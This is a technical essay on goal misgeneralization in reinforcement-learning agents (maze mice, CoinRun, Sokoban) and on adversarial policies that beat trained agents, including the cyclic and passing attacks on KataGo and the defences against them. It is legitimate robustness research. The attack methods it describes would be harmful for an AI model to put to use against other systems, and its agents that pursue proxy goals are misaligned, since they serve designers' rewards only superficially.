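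Turner found that the cheese vector worked in much the same way on the other networks from the same experiment, which had trained with cheese regions of different sizes, as long as the mouse ever went out of its way for cheese.

### Channels that point the wrong way

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* examines the same network's last convolutional layer. The researcher compared two mazes that differed by one wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse had to go up in the first maze and right in the second. The researcher then looked for channels that responded differently, and found that channel 121 was highly active in the first maze and channel 73 in the second.

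The table shows what happened in mazes where channel 73 was high and the mouse was on the decision square.

| Position of the cheese | Cheese is to the right | Mouse goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Training region | 98% | 98% |
| Elsewhere | 33% | 98% |

The mouse responded to the channel the same way in both cases, but outside the training region the channel usually pointed to the corner instead of the cheese. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the mouse was also closer to the cheese on average in the first row.

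Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of runs that reached the cheese from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. This shows that the channel affects the mouse's moves, but it is a weak test of why the mouse goes to the wrong place. A mouse heading for that corner seldom needs to go up, so anything that discouraged upward moves would probably help. Nearly half the runs still failed, which suggests that this channel isn't the only cause.

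### Several goals or a mistaken belief?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, including reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and that the situation determines which one it pursues. One reader of their early results objected that channel 55 might encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, meaning the network's record of the cheese's location. The mouse could then have only one goal, to reach the cheese, and go to the corner because it mistakenly places the cheese there. "Goal" here means what the later layers steer towards, given that record.

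The reader is probably right about the edits. Changing channel 55 has much the same effect as moving the cheese, and subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector to a maze that already contains cheese changes little, as we would expect if the vector only signals that cheese is present.

But a mistaken belief is a poor explanation of why the unedited mouse goes to the corner, because the network detects distant cheese but makes little use of it. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a 2024 follow-up, found that simple classifiers could use the activations in most layers to detect whether a maze contained cheese, with perfect accuracy and wherever the mouse was. Yet the cheese changed the mouse's moves only when the mouse was nearby, and its effect on the later layers shrank sharply once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally.

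This fits the rule suggested earlier, that these mice head for the corner and turn to the cheese only when it is near. The follow-up used mazes without walls, which the mouse never saw in training, so the exact range may differ in ordinary mazes. In the middle of an empty maze, the mouse showed no clear preference for any direction, so "go to the corner" describes its behaviour only roughly.

The misleading channels are consistent with both interpretations. A reader of *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* took them as evidence that different situations activate different circuits, and its author agreed. But channel 73 could equally represent a false belief about the direction of the cheese.

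A better test would use mazes in which the mouse passes the cheese by. The tester would strengthen the network's record of the cheese's true position and erase any sign of cheese in the corner. The mouse should then go to the cheese if it had only mistaken where the cheese was, but pass it by as before if it had a separate tendency to seek the corner. The closest existing experiment is adding the cheese vector, which failed to increase cheese-seeking. That result favours a separate tendency but isn't conclusive, because the cheese signal may already have been as strong as it could usefully be, and the experiment didn't erase any false record of cheese elsewhere in the network.

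The opposite edit would make the mouse ignore cheese wherever it was but leave the cheese's recorded position intact, which would change the goal without changing the belief. The cheese vector doesn't do this, since it works only for cheese near one place. The tester would also have to check that the position could still be decoded from the network, much as Arghal and colleagues decoded a language model's map of its grid.

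### Reading and writing plans in Sokoban

The mouse chooses one move at a time, but some agents record a whole route in advance. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent is a recurrent network with three layers. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move. The agent has no separate model of the game for trying out moves.

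Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use weighted sums of a network's activations. One probe used the 32 activations for a square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Both did far better than probes that received only the board, so the network had already computed much of what the agent would do.

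These predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route wouldn't work. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before acting, the probes' predictions became more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from this extra time around when the probes could decode its plans well.

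Bush and colleagues also wrote plans into the network to test whether the agent uses them, since an accurate prediction doesn't prove that it does. Each probe has a list of 32 weights for each possible answer, such as "left" or "never". Adding the weights for "left" to a square's 32 numbers makes the network represent "left" there more strongly. The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without edits, the agent chose the short route. They wrote "never" on squares of the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, with those for random vectors of similar size in brackets.

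| Route edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Box's | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random vectors sometimes worked too, and their results for the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points over five sets. The clearest evidence therefore comes from the box's route in layer 3, where random vectors almost always failed. Other agents may hold similar plans. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that navigation agents encode the path they are on across many units, and that this encoding becomes more refined during training.

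The Sokoban edits changed the route but not the target set, since every successful run still ended with all the boxes on targets. A tester who saved only the final configurations would have missed the effect. One could test whether a written plan can also change the endpoint by writing one that leaves a box beside its target and seeing whether the agent follows it.

Bush and colleagues also repeated the "never" edit at every step, so their experiment doesn't show how long a written plan would last by itself. Making the edit only once would test this by perturbing the agent's memory. If the agent then returned to the short route, its own planning would have corrected the change, much as a walking robot regains its stride after a push.

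## Game-playing agents and their opponents

A Sokoban level does nothing to stop the player, but an opponent at Go or football does. Suppose two players act at the same time and choose actions a and b, so that the next state is f(s, a, b). If π is the policy under test and ω is the opponent's policy, the closed loop is

s' = f(s, π(s), ω(s)).

While ω stays fixed, the opponent is part of the environment, like a motor or a slope. If the opponent adapts, the configuration has to include whatever it has learned. For example, a rock-paper-scissors opponent that always plays the move that would have won the last round has a memory of one move. An opponent that retrains between matches changes the dynamics in response to the policy, so a basin may have shrunk since a tester measured it.

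For a game-playing agent, the intended target set is the set of won positions, and which starting positions lead there depends on the opponent. Starting from an empty board, the Go program KataGo was far stronger in 2022 than the best human players, but it lost nearly every game to a program that amateurs could beat.

### Self-play and exploitability

Designers often train game-playing policies by self-play, in which the policy plays against itself or earlier copies of itself. Self-play doesn't require expert games, and the opponent improves along with the policy, so it is always about the right strength. But the policy practises only in situations that its own play produces.

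Researchers usually measure a game-playing agent by its win rate against a population of opponents, such as human players or other programs. A stricter measure is exploitability, the most that a best-responding opponent can gain above the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. The table gives the average score per round for three policies.

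| Policy | Against always scissors | Against always paper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock is the best policy in a population of scissors players and the worst in a population of paper players. No opponent can exploit a policy that plays each move with equal probability, but that policy only breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always plays scissors.

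Self-play can fail to find the mixture. If each new version learns only to beat the last one, training goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Every version beats its predecessor in every round but has an exploitability of 1. If each version instead responds to the average of all earlier ones, that average approaches playing each move a third of the time. Idealized forms of this procedure provably lead to an unexploitable strategy, but the proofs assume better responses than a neural network is guaranteed to learn.

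In large games, nobody can calculate exploitability. Training an adversary against the frozen policy gives a lower bound, because a better adversary might gain more. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) did this for a digital card game, Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. Only one opponent was trained per agent, so part of the gap could be luck.

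### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues started with agents that had learned simulated sports through at least 680 million time steps of self-play. They froze each agent and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, with reward only for the final result.

In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of games. An adversarial blocker won 86% by lying on the ground in a contorted position, which made the runner fall over without being touched. A limp blocker and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone doesn't explain the adversary's success.

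Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by fixing that part of the runner's observation at a typical starting position. The physics of the game stayed the same, but the runner now beat the adversary in 99% of games. Against the normal blocker, the runner did worse when it could not see its opponent, as expected, and the blocker's share of wins rose to 78%. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed rather than by physically getting in its way.

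The adversary's behavior and success depend on the game and the victim. In sumo wrestling, a player that falls loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead of falling. One victim fell while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less than normal opponents did. The attack was much weaker still when four-legged robots wrestled. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because only 15 numbers describe the opponent's joints, instead of 24, which gives the adversary less to manipulate. Four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't show which difference weakened the attack.

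Retraining the runner against a mixture of the adversary and the normal blocker cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, while the normal blocker's rose from 48% to 57%. A new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first one had, but it won by tripping the runner. The retraining may therefore have removed the runner's weakness to odd postures and left a weakness to more ordinary tactics.

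### Beating superhuman Go programs

The simulated athletes were not especially good at their sports, which may be why they lost. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried the same approach on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

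KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions considered per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits was already much stronger than any human.

The adversary could make only legal moves, but its search used a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. The first adversary found a trick that involved passing, but a simple rule then blocked the trick. Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring.

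This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move. If the players alternate colours, the value of Go is zero by symmetry, so this win rate puts KataGo's exploitability at a minimum of 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. More search helped only partly. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games (margin of error about 12 points) with ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

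The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. A ranking based on ordinary games would have put the adversary near the bottom and would not have shown that KataGo was vulnerable to it.

Against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the same adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. The programs are more vulnerable to the cyclic attack than these win rates suggest, because the adversary still predicted their moves as though they were KataGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including one in which he gave it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat Leela Zero with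 100,000 visits, and others have since reproduced the attack against several programs.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way, and later added more. The retrained networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own by training new adversaries against each. The table gives the new adversaries' win rates when the defended program used 65,536 visits.

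| Defence | Win rate of new cyclic attack |
|---|---|
| Self-play from hand-made cyclic positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| A vision transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78% |

The hand-made positions also failed to prevent a different kind of attack, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a group that KataGo had all but captured survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network with 512 visits, which is well above the amount of search needed to beat the best humans. It became less effective when KataGo searched more.

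In the second defence, an adversary and a defender trained in turn, and 18% of the defender's training games were against the latest adversary. The defender usually learned to win over 95% of games against that adversary, but the next one found another version of the ring. The differences between these versions, such as the size of the group inside the ring, hardly matter to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues then trained a separate adversary that had never met the earlier defenders. It used less than 5% of the final defender's computing power and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. So the defence made attacks harder, at least for that adversary.

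The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, to test whether convolution caused the weakness. Convolutional networks combine information from small patches of the board, so they might evaluate a group using local patterns that give the wrong result when the group forms a loop. A transformer can relate distant points directly. The new program played at the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits, but it also lost to cyclic attacks. Even the original adversary, which was not trained against it, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

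Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may never have to learn how rings behave. This is plausible, but their transformer experiment changed only the network and kept self-play, so it can't show whether the cause is self-play or a more general weakness of deep learning. Training a network of the same design against varied opponents would be a more direct test.

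### League training

Google DeepMind had already tried a way of making opponents more varied with AlphaStar, a program that reached Grandmaster level, the top tier of human players, at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An early attack can beat a player who is still building an economy, a solid defence can beat the early attack, and the player with the better economy can outgrow the defender.

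AlphaStar's main agents trained in a league, where they played against each other and against frozen copies of earlier agents so that they wouldn't forget how to beat old strategies. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and didn't need to be good all-round players. In rock-paper-scissors, an exploiter would play paper against the half-rock policy in the table. The policy would lose a quarter of a point per round on average until it evened out its choices.

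A league can remove only the weaknesses that its exploiters find. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) tested this in a smaller two-player task by freezing trained policies and training a new exploiter against each. Policies from a league, and from a related method that keeps adding best responses to a population, were generally harder to exploit than a policy trained without an opponent. But the exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every one of them. The comparison doesn't show how much a league improves on ordinary self-play, because the weakest policy was not trained by self-play.

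AlphaStar's rank is based on its win rate against human players, most of whom had no chance to practise against it, so it is weak evidence of how hard AlphaStar is to exploit. Wang and colleagues suggest that league training might help in Go, though it would take more computing power. The nine rounds of attack and retraining resembled a league with a single line of exploiters. All the exploiters used cyclic attacks, and finding them took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. A league for Go would need exploiters that search in more varied ways and use less computing power.

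### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

Later work has produced better networks but has not proved them robust. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined convolutional and transformer layers. In one test, their network won 60.9% of 19 × 19 games, compared with 53.6% for a purely convolutional network. It was also better at judging circular groups, but the circular positions came from games played by the existing adversary. Tseng and colleagues had shown that success against a known attack is little evidence of success against the next one.

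KataGo itself moved to transformers in August 2026. According to its training site, the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all the earlier ones. The site's ratings come from more than two million games between KataGo networks. These games include a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none of the networks was trained specifically to exploit another. It is therefore unclear whether the new transformers can withstand a newly trained adversary, and the earlier transformer's defeats are a reason to doubt that they can.

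People can also beat KataGo at ordinary Go with a head start. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that Shin began the deciding game with an estimated lead of 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. He avoided fights, held on to his territory and won by 11.5 points. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours.

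These defeats don't reveal a blind spot like the ring. A start so far behind is almost certainly outside KataGo's basin against a perfect opponent, but KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals with the same handicap. The match shows again that the basin depends on the opponent. A tester who reports a win rate should also report the handicap and time limits.

### Missing the win or aiming elsewhere?

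A policy that loses to an adversary may be aiming to win but failing, or it may converge on something else that usually wins, as the always-rock player does. Against scissors players it wins every round, so it looks as if it aims to win. If we reversed the scoring, so that scissors beats rock and paper beats scissors, and told the player, a policy that aimed to win would switch to paper, but the always-rock player would keep playing rock and lose every round.

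Changing the scoring is informative only if the policy can observe the change. KataGo is a good subject because a single network handles many sets of rules, and users have been able to choose between several kinds of scoring since version 1.3. A tester could collect positions where the best move depends on the scoring and check whether KataGo's move changes accordingly.

The passing trick found by the first Go adversary comes close to testing which goal KataGo learned. The adversary left scattered stones inside KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that these stones were dead and remove them, but the computer rules in force did not, so neither player scored that territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed anyway. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won on points. It won 99.9% of games this way. KataGo's behaviour fits "reach a position that people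 would score as a win" better than "win under these rules". Rescoring the lost games with the dead stones removed would show how often KataGo had reached such a position.

The cyclic attack looks more like a failure to achieve the intended goal. Losing a huge group is bad under any normal scoring rules, so changing the rules would not turn these losses into wins. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this estimate only one move before the capture. With more search, its estimates become more accurate and it loses less often, as we would expect if it aims to win but misjudges the position.

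A capability failure is a simpler description of KataGo's play in these games than goal misgeneralization, because KataGo seems to gain nothing in them that it pursues elsewhere. One could also describe its target as "positions that its network rates as won". But KataGo, unlike the CoinRun agent, uses its value estimates to choose moves, so this description predicts the same play as "aims to win but misjudges rings" and suggests the same repair, which is to correct the estimates. A capability failure is also the simpler description for the runner, which headed for the finish line and nearly always reached it once it could no longer see the adversary.

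A policy may also be aiming for a large score. A tester can check this by offering it a choice between a safe win and a riskier move with a larger margin. Suppose one move is certain to win by 2 points, while another has a 90% chance of winning by 30 and otherwise loses by 10. The risky move has the higher average margin, 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 10 = 26 points, but the safe one wins more often. A policy that repeatedly takes the risky move, even though its own estimates show the danger, is pursuing points. If it estimates that both moves are safe, choosing the larger margin is much weaker evidence, because the policy sees no added risk of losing.

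This test needs care with KataGo because its designers gave points some weight in its search, so a mild preference for large margins would be intended. The tester also needs positions in which a risky move would actually lower the chance of winning. When one side is far ahead, its estimated chance of winning is close to 100% whatever it plays, which is why *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) compares moves by differences in score when it builds test positions for Go.

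It is better to test a policy on positions where the right answer is known. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) compared KataGo with perfect play on endgame puzzles, for which a solver can calculate the exact score and the best moves. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) used Connect Four and Chomp, two small solved games, and found that agents trained like KataGo can play very well overall while persistently missing moves that perfect play requires. In such games, a tester can list every move that gives up a win and check what the policy gained instead. If the mistakes have nothing in common, the policy is probably trying to win and falling short. If they consistently gain points, captured stones or some other feature that went with winning in training, that feature may be the policy's real goal.

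## Training that changes which target a policy learns

A feature that was correlated with winning in training doesn't always become the policy's goal, and designers can influence whether it does. Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over to new levels, since otherwise the policy memorizes sequences of actions. Some proxy goal must also fit the rewards in training but not afterwards. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so which goal the policy learns depends largely on which is easier for the network to learn.

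A proxy can be easier to learn because the network can detect it from simpler features, or because the agent achieves it more often than it earns the reward. An agent can move right in CoinRun without recognizing a coin, and the agent in the key-collecting game picked up keys more often than it opened chests. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who tend to care more about food and love.

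Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the effect of simpler features in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese, which lay on a dish in most training mazes. The network received each maze as a stack of grids. One grid marked the cheese, and the researchers varied how many identical grids marked the dish. With one dish grid, standard training usually taught the mouse to seek the cheese, even when few mazes separated it from the dish. With more dish grids, the mouse was much more likely to learn to seek the dish. The rewards hadn't changed, so the dish's prominence in the input must have caused the difference.

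### A few exceptions in training

A proxy is also easier to learn if training rarely contradicts it. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Random placement in 2% of levels made the agents run past the coin much less often, and larger shares helped more. The researchers recorded deaths and stuck agents separately, because an agent that dies early never runs past the coin either. The test levels were not completely new to these agents, since some of their training levels also had randomly placed coins.

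The exceptions in training don't have to cover every position. Shah and colleagues placed coins at random in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then also collected coins elsewhere. But in the maze with the cheese near one corner, the corner kept influencing the mouse until training varied the cheese's position over quite a large region. The layout may explain the difference. An agent that runs right and turns to the coin once it is near will find coins almost anywhere in a CoinRun level, because it crosses the whole level. A mouse that heads for the corner and turns to the cheese only once it is near may never get close enough. The CoinRun agent may therefore have kept part of its old habit of running right.

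### Average return and worst-case regret

Standard training can overlook rare exceptions because it maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels, and it never does so perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse this by sorting levels into two kinds:

- A level doesn't separate the two goals if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal.
- A level separates them by C if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns over C less than the best possible return for the intended goal.

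Suppose the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior on 1% of training levels, and following the proxy on those levels lowers return by 1 unit. A policy that always follows the proxy then falls 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 short of the best average return. If training stops once a policy is within 0.02 of the best average, it may stop at this one. If the two goals call for different behavior on every level after deployment, the same policy loses 1 unit on every level.

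The paper's first theorem generalizes this. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, let α be the share of separating levels in training, and let ε be the shortfall allowed in training. If α ≤ ε, some policy meets the training standard but pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment, where it falls short of the best return by more than βC. Here β is the share of separating levels in deployment. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

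The proposed remedy is to train against the policy's regret. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected return for the intended goal. An adversary picks the mix of levels on which the policy's average regret is highest, and training looks for the policy that keeps this worst case as low as possible (minimax expected regret). In the example, the adversary would pick only separating levels, so ignoring them would cost 1 instead of 0.01.

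By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the minimum worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mix of levels. With ε = 0.02, the return of the policy in the example would be at most 0.02 below the best possible in deployment. If the adversary's choice can fall short of the worst case by up to η, the limit becomes ε + η.

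The guarantee is weaker if the policy can't see everything about the level. In the corridor where the controls may be swapped, the policy has to guess its first move, so some regret is unavoidable. Once its regret on other levels has fallen to that amount, training against the adversary provides no incentive to reduce it further.

Picking the levels with the lowest return would not work as well. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the adversary's levels for most training mixes, compared with 18% of ordinary generated levels, and the policies failed even at normal mazes. An unsolvable maze has low return but zero regret, because no policy could do better there.

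### Regret-based training in grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared training methods in three sets of random 13 × 13 mazes. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. The second had the cheese and the dish, with six grids marking the dish, and the third had keys and chests. Separating levels made up 0.001% to 10% of the training mix, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

The standard method, domain randomization, drew levels directly from this mix. The regret-based methods kept a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trained the policy on those. One, prioritized level replay, could only keep or discard levels drawn from the mix. The other, ACCEL, also made small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, but in the main experiments these changes never turned an ordinary level into a separating one.

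To avoid misgeneralization, domain randomization needed about 10% of training levels to separate the goals in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish mazes. In the corner mazes, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The best version of ACCEL was robust in all three sets of mazes, even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals.

That version used a program to calculate the best possible return for each maze exactly, which designers can seldom do. The more practical version estimated regret as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level minus its current average. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in the key mazes. Separating levels there had only three chests, and the agent rarely achieved a high return in them by chance. Its estimated regret was therefore misleadingly small, and the adversary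 concentrated on other levels. ACCEL's greater freedom seems to have made the error worse, since prioritized level replay was less affected.

The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run, so domain randomization might have caught up with more training. The researchers tested this only in the dish mazes. A longer run helped when 0.1% of the levels separated the goals, but when fewer did, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization prevented less misgeneralization than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

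### Finding and rewarding the exceptions

Regret-based training doesn't require designers to know the proxy in advance, but they must be able to produce levels that contradict it. When the mix contained no such levels, the main version of ACCEL had none to amplify. Another version, which could move the cheese anywhere, prevented misgeneralization even without such levels in the mix, but the designers still had to allow the cheese's position to vary. Adversarial training against pushes has the same limitation, since it only prepares a robot for disturbances that the adversary can produce.

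The reward must also be right in the separating levels, and regret-based training makes mistakes there more harmful. Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for avoiding the cheese in one maze out of 10,000. The error would hardly affect domain randomization, but a regret-based adversary would select that maze repeatedly because a cheese-seeking mouse does badly in it. Designers should therefore inspect the levels that the adversary picks most often.

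### Goals from earlier training

Exceptions may work less well if training introduces them after a policy has learned a proxy. Brown and Young trained maze agents on two goals in succession, and their results show how much earlier training can matter. They averaged each agent's preference scores over all objects with a given colour or shape.

An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. The same pattern appeared across the two-stage agents, whether or not their two goals shared a feature. The second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so the agent lost nothing by continuing to value blue diamonds.

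Shape usually mattered more than colour, but not for every training object. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. The cross shape had the strongest influence of any feature and black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black.

When the two goals shared a feature, the shared feature hindered learning of the new one, so reversing the training order could change an agent's preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong order effect when the goals had nothing in common.

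When the goal changed, reward usually dropped and then recovered quickly. In some sequences it didn't drop, because the agent was already pursuing a feature of the new goal. A smooth reward curve can therefore mean that the policy learned little from the second stage.

### Predicting preferences from the training sequence

The model of feature values described earlier is a simplified version of latent policy gradients, the method that Brown and Young use to predict preferences. The full method simulates training by adjusting ten numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. These ten numbers determine the value of each colour and shape. An object's value v is still the sum of the values of its colour and shape. If the object is alone in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability e^v/(1 + e^v).

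Each simulated stage raises this probability, but a bonus for randomness, with weight τ, stops v from rising beyond 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so a goal's value settles at about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching it 81% of the time. Let u be the list of feature values, and let φ be a list with a 1 for each of the goal's features and a 0 for every other. If a stage runs until v settles, the feature values become

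u_new = u_old + (1/τ − v) × Mφ / (φ·Mφ).

The first bracket is how far the goal's value still has to rise. M is a fitted table of how strongly training on one feature changes the value of another. For a red cross, the entries of Mφ are 4.1 for red and 8.5 for cross, so "cross" gets about two thirds of the rise. Starting every value at zero, which is slightly simpler than the fitted model, gives these results:

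| Training goals | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The shared feature leaves less for the new one to gain, as in the earlier example with rings. "Cross" ends at 0.36 in the third row, compared with 0.82 when the red cross comes first.

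Brown and Young measured the method's error as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. When they fitted the method to one-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage ones, the error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for assigning every outcome equal probability. A version that used only the last goal had an error of 0.264, so the earlier goal matters too. Ignoring the order of the goals raised the error only to 0.202.

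### Asking for help and choosing between goals

If designers can't produce separating levels before deployment, the agent can ask for help when it meets one. In the CoinRun experiment by Trinh and colleagues, a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, chose the action whenever the first agent seemed uncertain. This raised the share of coins collected, but asking for help at random moments worked better. Random requests also did about as well as a program that looked for unusual observations, and they probably brought help earlier, before the agent had passed the coin.

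Trinh and colleagues showed that better timing is possible by training a program on the test levels to decide, from the game's images, when to ask for help. It asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't, and the agent and expert together did better than the expert alone. A second program saw only the first agent's internal features, and it asked more often when the coin was absent, mostly near ledges. Both programs needed the test levels for training, so their results show how much room there is for improvement but don't offer a practical remedy. Asking for help changes the closed loop but leaves the policy unchanged, so without the expert the agent would go back to running past the coin.

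Armstrong and colleagues changed the policy using new levels but no rewards from them. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, and their company's proprietary algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person selected one of these rewards by choosing between two pictures, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps. It collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. A version that used the average of both rewards, with no human choice, collected it in 65.4%.

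The agent also turned back for coins it had passed, which is good evidence that its target had changed. But it still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so the paper's title, which refers to solving goal misgeneralisation, overstates the result. Comparing it with an agent trained on the same levels with the true reward would have shown how many of those misses came from a lack of skill.

Giulio Starace's 2023 master's thesis, *Addressing goal misgeneralization with natural language interfaces*, explores another approach, describing the agent's task to it in words. If every training level came with the instruction "get the coin", the network could ignore the words. The instructions therefore have to vary, and different ones have to require different behaviour in the same level. A tester can then keep the level fixed, change the instruction and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

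### From mazes to larger systems

The lesson from the mazes, that a proxy can survive if training rarely penalizes it, should also apply to larger systems, because the argument doesn't depend on network size. The thresholds are much less likely to carry over, because even among these small games the share of exceptions that standard training needed ranged from 2% or less to about 10%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to improve as AI systems become more capable, because the adversary will become more capable too. But in their own results, the more flexible adversary did worse in the key mazes when its regret estimates were poor. Designers can often calculate or approximate the best possible return for a robot in a simulator, but for an assistant that handles open-ended requests, they may not know the best possible answer or whether the reward is right in unusual cases.

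The results on training history are harder to extend. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages, with one training run per sequence. Their agents also began with random weights, whereas a large language model learns from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning. In such a model, a goal's value may not be a simple sum over the goal's features. The order effect would be fairly easy to check by training two copies of a language model on the same two tasks in opposite orders and comparing their choices in situations that neither task covered.
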